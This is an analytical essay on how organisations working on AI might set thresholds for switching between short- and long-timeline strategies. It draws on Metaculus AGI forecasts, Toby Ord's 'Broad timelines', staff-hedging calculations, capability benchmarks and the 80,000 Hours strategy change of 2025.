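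Urgent safety work is probably different, because its first useful year matters most. An AI company that has workable safety procedures when AGI arrives is much better off than one with none, while having had them for eight years instead of seven adds little. Suppose each doubling of the useful time is worth the same amount. An extra year is then worth twice as much with two useful years left as with four. If the payoff difference on the urgent side grows in this way, the best triggers for a group that is indifferent at seven years are:

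| Time the programme needs to pay off | Take up the short plan at | Return to the long plan at |
|---|---|---|
| No deadline | 4.4 years remaining | 9.6 years remaining |
| 3 years | 4.9 | 9.6 |
| 5 years | 5.4 | 9.7 |

The urgent side of the band shrinks from 2.6 years to 1.6 as the programme's length approaches the years remaining, while the other side barely changes. These triggers are still uncomfortably late. The five-year programme would start with only about five months to spare, because the calculation leaves out the steady fall in years remaining. Including it would make both programmes start earlier.

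Real forecasts are distributions instead of fixed deadlines, so delay gradually lowers the chance of finishing before AGI. Interpolating between the quartiles of Metaculus's strong question gives a three-year programme a 73% chance of finishing before AGI if it had started on 20 June 2026, and a 60% chance if it started on 26 October. Each further year of delay would have lowered that chance by about six percentage points on the June forecast, and would lower it by about nine on the October forecast. If finishing in time is worth three years of the organisation's normal output, a year's delay on the October forecast reduces expected output by 0.28 of a year's worth, so waiting just under two years would lose as much as a switch.

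Once fewer years remain than a programme needs, the programme will probably finish too late, so a trigger for starting it has little use. An organisation in that position needs a shorter programme, with a trigger based on how long that one takes.

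## Should an organisation switch strategy on the median forecast?

The median works as a trigger only if the threshold for adopting a plan is well apart from the threshold for dropping it, and even then it leaves out most of what a planner needs to know. Based on the strong question's readings since late 2024, an organisation with a single threshold would have switched plans three times in 15 months. One that divided its staff according to the chance of AGI arriving early would have moved only a few people at a time. 80,000 Hours, which changed its strategy in 2025 because AGI seemed close, said it would need strong reasons to change again but gave no number.

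### Trying the rules on past readings

The example group finds its two plans equally good at seven years remaining and loses half a year's output with each switch. Suppose it starts on the long plan on 22 December 2024, when the Metaculus median on the strong question was seven years and ten days away, and checks the ten known readings from then until October 2026. Earlier readings had fallen from about 50 years to 35, 17, 10 and 8.5, so none of the rules below would have made the group switch before that date. The big reversal of 2020 and 2021, from 12 years remaining to 26, happened on the weak question.

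With a single threshold of seven years, the group adopts the short plan at the start of 2025, when the median forecast is 6.5 years away. It returns to the long plan in October 2025, when the median is 7.6 years away. On 15 March 2026, Longterm Wiki's copy of the forecast shows a median of September 2032, again 6.5 years away, so the group switches back to the short plan. It has spent four and a half months on the long plan, less time than the two changeovers take.

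A smoothed forecast moves less than the raw median. The one used here averages each new median date with the previous smoothed estimate. It uses only six of the ten readings, because several are just days or weeks apart.

| Reading | Median | Smoothed median | Years remaining | Smoothed years remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | January 2032 | January 2032 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| February 2025 | April 2030 | February 2031 | 5.1 | 6.0 |
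| October 2025 | June 2033 | April 2032 | 7.6 | 6.5 |
| January 2026 | November 2033 | January 2033 | 7.8 | 7.0 |
| June 2026 | February 2033 | February 2033 | 6.7 | 6.6 |
| October 2026 | November 2030 | December 2031 | 4.0 | 5.2 |

An organisation should smooth the forecast date rather than the years remaining, because averaging the years remaining treats the passing of time as noise. Here, that would have given 7.3 years in January 2026 instead of 7.0.

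The next table compares six rules, with losses measured in years of the group's normal output. As in the previous section, the better plan produces an extra 10% of normal output for each year that the forecast is past seven. The last column is calculated as if the raw median were correct and moved in a straight line from each reading to the next.

| Rule | Took up the short plan | Switches | Lost by switching | Lost on the wrong plan |
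|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line at 7 | start of 2025, then March 2026 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.01 |
| In at 7, out at 9 | start of 2025 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| In at 5, out at 9 | October 2026 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| In at 4, out at 10 | not yet | 0 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Smoothed, one line at 7 | February 2025 | 1 or 3 | 0.5 or 1.5 | about 0.04 |
| Smoothed, in at 5, out at 9 | not yet | 0 | 0 | 0.14 |

The single line is clearly the worst rule. It kept the group on the better plan almost all the time, but the group lost one and a half years of output to gain a few weeks' worth. Smoothing the forecast helps, but not enough with a single line. In January 2026 the smoothed forecast was within days of seven years, and the known medians aren't precise enough to show whether it was above or below. If it was above, the group would have switched to the long plan and back again by June.

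A group that adopted the short plan when the forecast fell below seven years, and dropped it only above nine, would have switched quickly and never switched back. With an entry threshold of five years, it would have first switched almost 22 months later. That is three to seven months after March 2026, when the forecast fell below seven years and stayed there, depending on when it passed five. Smoothing would add to that delay. If the median stays at November 2030, a group using the smoothed band would switch at its next half-yearly review, in April 2027.

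The two rules that have not led to a switch show the smallest losses only because the readings stop in October 2026. With four years remaining, a group still on the long plan is losing output at a rate of 30% a year, and that rate rises as the median date approaches. The group with the widest band missed its trigger by thirteen days. If being late is four times as harmful as being hasty, its loss so far is 0.55 years rather than 0.14, slightly more than the loss of the group that switched at the start of 2025.

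### How much the results owe to hindsight

Anyone who picks nine as the upper edge today already knows that the forecast peaked at 7.8. Any edge from eight upwards would have given the same result, so these readings can't show whether nine is better than eight or fifteen. They include only three sizeable movements, one rise and two falls, and a rule fitted to so few may not work for the next one.

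A band does worse on the weak question's early history. With a band from seven to nine years, a group gives up its urgent plan only once the years remaining have grown about 29% from the entry point. A group using the same proportions in 2020, with a band from 15 to 19 years, would have adopted its urgent plan in August 2020, dropped it by October 2021 and adopted it again in April 2022. It would have switched three times, as often as a group using the single line in 2025 and 2026. A band can therefore work in one period and fail in another, although the peak of 2047 comes from one commenter under Leong's post, who could only guess at the reason for it.

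Choosing the band from costs alone avoids this kind of fitting, but the result still depends on how the median date is assumed to move. The formula in the previous section puts the entry point at 4.4 years if the date slips by a year every year, and at 5.9 if it tends to stay where it is. The group would have waited until October 2026 under the first assumption, but acted in February 2025 under the second, when the median was 5.1 years away. The 5.1-year figure comes from a single stored copy of the Metaculus page, which may have been out of date. The rule that enters at seven years doesn't depend on that copy, because the forecast was already below seven in January.

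Strategy reviews take months, but the rules also assume that the group can decide on the day of the reading. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, says that his explanation of why timelines had lengthened may be the worst-timed thing he has ever published, because opinion reversed as he was finishing the research. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as slop that would need another decade of work, and two months later he called them a powerful alien tool. An organisation that had started a five-month review in October 2025, when the case for longer timelines was strongest, would have finished it in March 2026, after the forecast had crossed back.

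### The case for broad timelines

Toby Ord's essay *Broad timelines* suggests no longer planning around a single date. Ord forecasts the arrival of transformative AI, which he loosely defines as AI that could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, but his 80% interval runs from three years to a hundred.

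He is so unsure because well-informed people disagree, and a narrow forecast would mean assuming that those on the other side are almost certainly wrong. Another reason is that many of those people are very unsure themselves, including Kokotajlo, despite his reputation for short timelines.

A five-year project can therefore still be worthwhile. Ord considered writing another book, which he thinks would take about five years to have an effect. He gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving in that time, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would have without that risk. If someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, he guesses that it will still be the best about half the time once they allow for AI timelines. Founding a research field or training students may be several times as valuable as the next-best option, and would then still be more valuable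 after a 20% discount.

Ord also wants people to hedge against early arrival by preparing for it somewhat more than its probability alone would justify. He thinks governments, academics and civil society hedge far too little. He suspects that people who already work on AI safety do plenty of hedging, and that some have gone beyond it and are betting on early arrival.

His advice is mostly about the community's whole portfolio of work, which matters for triggers because many organisations read the same Metaculus page. If ten of them all switch at seven years, the field drops its long-term projects in one month and its urgent ones in another. If their entry points are spread between four and nine years, the field moves gradually, even though each organisation still switches completely. An organisation should therefore consider what the others will do at its trigger point, because long-term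 projects become more valuable when everyone else leaves them for urgent work.

Ord warns against two responses to uncertainty. One is to pick whichever credible date is most convenient. He compares this to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as usual because some experts think it won't erupt. The other is to wait until the experts agree, which they probably won't do until transformative AI is nearly here and there is only time for a hurried response.

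Neither warning is an argument against an inaction band. Despite the name, a group inside its band is still carrying out one of its plans and is only putting off the switch to the other. But a group that has no plan for early AGI can't use a band as an excuse for not making one, because it would have nothing to switch to.

### What a two-year shift in the median changes

If timelines are as broad as Ord thinks, a two-year shift in the median might change the chance of AGI by any particular year by only a few percentage points. An organisation that switched strategy because of such a shift could therefore be reacting to a small change in the outlook. The claim is easy to check on the two distributions that *Broad timelines* describes in most detail, Ord's own and Kokotajlo's.

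The table moves each median two years later by stretching the whole distribution, because the strong question's quartiles have moved roughly in proportion. Ord's median wait goes from 12 years to 14, and Kokotajlo's from four to six. The results are approximate because they rely on linear interpolation between the published points.

| Forecast in early 2026 | AI arrives | Original chance | With the median two years later |
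|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | within 3 years | 10% | 9% |
| Ord | within 5 years | 20% | 16% |
| Ord | within 12 years | 50% | 43% |
| Kokotajlo | by January 2029 | 28% | 19% |
| Kokotajlo | by January 2033 | 63% | 53% |
| Kokotajlo | by January 2037 | 76% | 64% |

The claim is about right for Ord's near dates but wrong for Kokotajlo's forecast, where a two-year shift changes the chances by about ten percentage points, because two years is half of Kokotajlo's median wait and only a sixth of Ord's. The effect also depends on how the forecast moves. If Ord's whole curve moved two years later without stretching, the chance he gives to AGI arriving within five years would fall from 20% to 10%.

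The strong question's forecast moved more like Kokotajlo's forecast in 2026. Its median moved 27 months earlier between June and October, while its probability of AGI before 2030 rose from 30% to 42%, and before 2035 from about 56% to 67%.

Whether a shift of ten points, or even four, should change a plan depends on the plan. Ord's chance of arrival within five years fell by four points, from 20% to 16%. A project that needs five years before AI arrives now has an 84% chance of getting them instead of 80%, so its expected value rises by a twentieth. A project that is useful only if AI arrives within five years loses a fifth of its expected value. Long-term work is therefore much less sensitive to these shifts than urgent work, and an organisation with a good long-term programme has little reason to drop it each time the median moves by two years.

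### The case for a fast response

The world would be least prepared for AGI if it came early, so work aimed at that case may be worth more than its probability alone would imply. Ord agrees that direct work on AI safety is more valuable now because fewer people are doing it than probably will be later. He thinks that in some cases this outweighs the risk that a project produces results only after transformative AI has arrived. It is also easier to plan for a world that still looks like today's than for the world of 2040. Urgent work often remains useful if AGI comes later. For example, a safety procedure developed in 2027 would still work in 2032, while a training scheme would do little good if it were only half finished when AGI arrived in 2028.

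On this view, a group should respond quickly when forecasts shorten and slowly when they lengthen. The rule that adopts the short plan when the median falls to seven years, and drops it when the median rises to nine, does this. For several months after the group followed the rule, the switch looked like a false alarm. Staying on the short plan through that period lost only about ten days' output, less than the switch itself did. The two plans stayed nearly equal in value because the forecast never went more than 0.8 years past the line between them.

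A fast response can also harm an organisation's reputation, which the example group's costs don't include. *Broad timelines* warns that when a named year passes without incident, the public may dismiss everyone who mentioned it. Ord therefore advises against saying things that would discredit the field if AI takes longer, and against compromising one's values to please the people now running the leading companies and governments. An organisation can avoid much of this harm by moving staff to urgent work quickly while describing the forecast as a range.

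Hedging also offers something between the two plans. Suppose a group can divide its staff between work for early arrival and work for late arrival, and each doubling of the staff on either one adds the same amount of value. Let p be the chance of early arrival, and let success in that case be worth k times as much. The group then wants to maximise

k·p·log(s) + (1 − p)·log(1 − s)

where s is the share of staff on early-arrival work. Setting the slope to zero gives

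s = kp / (kp + 1 − p)

With k = 1, the share of staff on urgent work equals the probability of early arrival. With k = 2, a 28% chance of early arrival puts 44% of staff on urgent work. If the chance drops to 19%, as Kokotajlo's would after a two-year shift, the share falls to 32%. In a group of 25, three people would move off urgent work.

### Fixed-date probabilities

A plan usually has a deadline, so the chance of AGI before a stated year is more directly useful to a planner than the median. The table gives that chance for the strong question, along with the chance of AGI in the four years after each reading (the rolling chance). Both figures come from interpolating between the quartiles. The last column applies the formula above to the rolling chance, with k = 2 and 25 staff.

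| Reading | Years remaining | AGI before 2030 | AGI within four years | Staff on urgent work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 7.0 | 39% | 33% | 12 |
| February 2025 | 5.1 | 48% | 42% | 15 |
| October 2025 | 7.6 | 32% | 31% | 12 |
| June 2026 | 6.7 | 30% | 33% | 12 |
| October 2026 | 4.0 | 42% | 50% | 17 |

An organisation that uses probabilities still needs a band, because with a single threshold at 40% it would have switched three times on either measure. But probabilities better show how much a change in the forecast affects a particular programme. Between October 2025 and October 2026, the forecast number of years until AGI fell by almost half, while a four-year programme's chance of finishing before AGI fell from 69% to 50%. If the alternative delivers its benefit immediately, a programme with at least 1.4 times the alternative's expected value in October 2025 was still the better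 choice in October 2026.

The hedged group would have moved three people in February 2025, three back by October and five in October 2026. If each move loses half a year of that person's output, the total loss is 5.5 person-years. The group with one line at seven would have moved all 25 people three times and lost 37.5 person-years. If the hedged group had also ignored any change of fewer than four people, it would have moved only the five in October 2026. Hedging isn't an option for every group, because some are too small to run two plans at once, and half a team may achieve much less than half the result.

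The probability of AGI before a fixed year suits a group with an outside deadline, such as an election, but it expires. By late 2029 the chance of AGI before 2030 will be near zero or near one, and a group that still uses it will have to choose a new year and threshold. The probability of AGI within a rolling window, a set number of years from the current date, avoids this problem and matches the length of the programme, though it can drift in a predictable direction.

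### Measured capabilities

Tests of what AI systems can do are attractive triggers for changing strategy because their results don't change when forecasters join a website or read each other's posts. In late 2025 they would have been a better guide than the median forecast. Wiblin says that even on the most pessimistic reading of Epoch's Capabilities Index, AI was then advancing as fast as it ever had. A group that waited for measured progress to slow before returning to its plan for long timelines would not have switched when the median rose that year.

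But a capability trigger is useful only if the capability can still be measured when models reach it. METR's time horizon is probably the most closely watched measure of AI progress, and by July 2026 the best models had reached the top of its scale. METR couldn't produce harder tasks fast enough, so it could say only that these models often complete work that takes a person 12 to 24 hours. If an organisation had chosen a 40-hour time horizon as its trigger, METR could not have reliably measured whether models had reached it.

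A model that passes such a threshold may also be less capable than the result suggests. Wiblin points out that METR's tasks are cleanly specified software work, and that its human testers had never seen the code. Someone who knew the code well might finish in a tenth of the time. The usual measure also requires only 50% success. By METR's rule of thumb, a model at that level always completes about a third of the tasks, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest, so repeated attempts won't get it through every task.

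Revenue is less artificial, since customers pay only for what they find useful, but its short-run trends can be extreme. Anthropic's revenue grew at an annualised rate of 8,400% over five and a half months. Wiblin calculates that if this continued, the company's revenue would equal the world's economic output by early 2028. A trigger based on revenue growth would have to measure it over a long period, which would make the trigger much slower to respond.

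The best capability triggers are probably the ones that make a particular plan necessary. If a group's plan for short timelines is to write rules for unsupervised AI agents, it should start when companies begin using them, whatever the median AGI forecast. Tests on messy work would also guard against reading too much into coding scores. Researchers have put AI in charge of a real café and a real shop, where it has to deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork, and it still struggles. But a group shouldn't wait for AI to succeed there before preparing for AGI, because AI companies may automate much of their research before any AI can run a café.

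### Scheduled reviews

An organisation can also limit its reversals by reconsidering its strategy only on fixed dates. This caps the number of switches and gives staff a period in which they can rely on the plan. It doesn't make the decision any better, because the forecast on the day may be unusual. With one line at seven and a yearly review, the example group would have recorded these results:

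| Month of review | First review | Second review |
|---|---|---|
| January | 6.5 years, short plan | 7.8 years, long plan |
| February | 5.1 years, short plan | 7.1 years, long plan |
| October | 7.6 years, long plan | 4.0 years, short plan |

(The first two rows are for 2025 and 2026, and so is the third.)

Groups that met in January, February or October would all have spent most of 2026 on the long plan while the forecast fell to four years, though the October group would have corrected itself at the end of the year. With an exit at nine years, none of them would have chosen the long plan in early 2026, so a schedule works better with a band than in place of one.

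A yearly review is also too slow for some news. The strong median moved 27 months earlier between June and October 2026, but an organisation that reviews its strategy every June would not respond until June 2027. It could hold an extra review after an event named in advance, such as a new measurement that shows progress at twice the previous rate, and switch at that review only if the forecast and the measurement agree. This rule would have blocked the return to the long plan in October 2025, when only the forecast had moved, though it also has the benefit of hindsight.

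### What 80,000 Hours said when it changed strategy

80,000 Hours (2025) announced on the Effective Altruism Forum that it would put its proactive effort into helping people work on a safe transition to AGI. It gave three reasons. AGI by 2030 had become plausible, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. There was still time to influence AGI before governments and companies settled the laws and norms around it. And the charity was well placed to help people do so.

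The charity announced its decision soon after the median forecast on the strong question reached its low in February 2025, but it based its case on the growth of inputs to AI and the speed of recent progress, not on that median. It called the decision a bet that might fail. It would do little or no new research on careers outside AI and spend less on building the wider effective altruism community, but it would keep its old articles online and still publish its general career guide as a book.

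The charity said it would have a "reasonably high threshold" for changing course again, but named no date, probability or benchmark. It planned to identify signs that the strategy was going wrong, such as news about the likely path of AI or about its own impact, and to revisit its priorities after 2025.

80,000 Hours has since shown what a high threshold can mean in practice, by keeping its strategy when its forecast lengthened and changing only the wording. Until January 2026, the website version of *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) referred to AGI by 2030. The wording is now "within the next decade". In a note, the charity explains that it still considers 2030 plausible but thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, with less than a 50% chance of either. Keeping the strategy was fortunate, since the strong median had returned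 to 2030 by October.

Switching was also harder for some of the charity's programmes than for others. Its careers advisers already gave priority to people interested in AI, so they had little to change. Its job board could keep listing other jobs without getting in the way of AI ones. But an article on another topic took up time that a writer could have spent on AI. An organisation like this can set a different band for each programme, so that its job board follows the forecast closely and its writers move only after a large and lasting change.

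One commenter on the announcement thought the charity had underestimated what it was giving up. Over thirteen years it had earned search rankings, a known name and people's trust in its advice on many causes, and new projects couldn't replace those quickly. The commenter wanted a separate organisation for AGI, with a smaller version of the old 80,000 Hours kept running alongside it. A staff member replied that a separate website remained possible, but that the existing site didn't convey how urgent the charity now thought AI was. The disagreement is about how easily the switch could be reversed. If trust among people who care about other causes is slow to return, switching back will be much harder than switching was.

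Another commenter, untanglerfish, asked for a public commitment to return to the broader focus if AI investment fell below some number of billions of dollars a year, or if models failed a chosen benchmark by 2030. The commenter left both numbers blank. The benchmark condition couldn't take effect for almost five years, and the METR example shows that a test can easily stop being useful before its deadline.

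The case for the investment clause is stronger. In January 2026 Wiblin argued that 2028 to 2032 could be a make-or-break period for AGI, because until then the industry can grow by taking chips, electricity and technical staff from the rest of the economy. By 2032 little will be left to take, and a single model could cost a trillion dollars or more to train. If investors lose patience before then, progress will probably slow, and the chance of AGI in each later year will fall. Spending is nowhere near such a pullback, since the largest data-centre companies may invest about $600 billion in AI in 2026. A sensible clause would therefore refer to a sustained fall in investment, perhaps over two years, rather than a fixed sum that growth has already made irrelevant.
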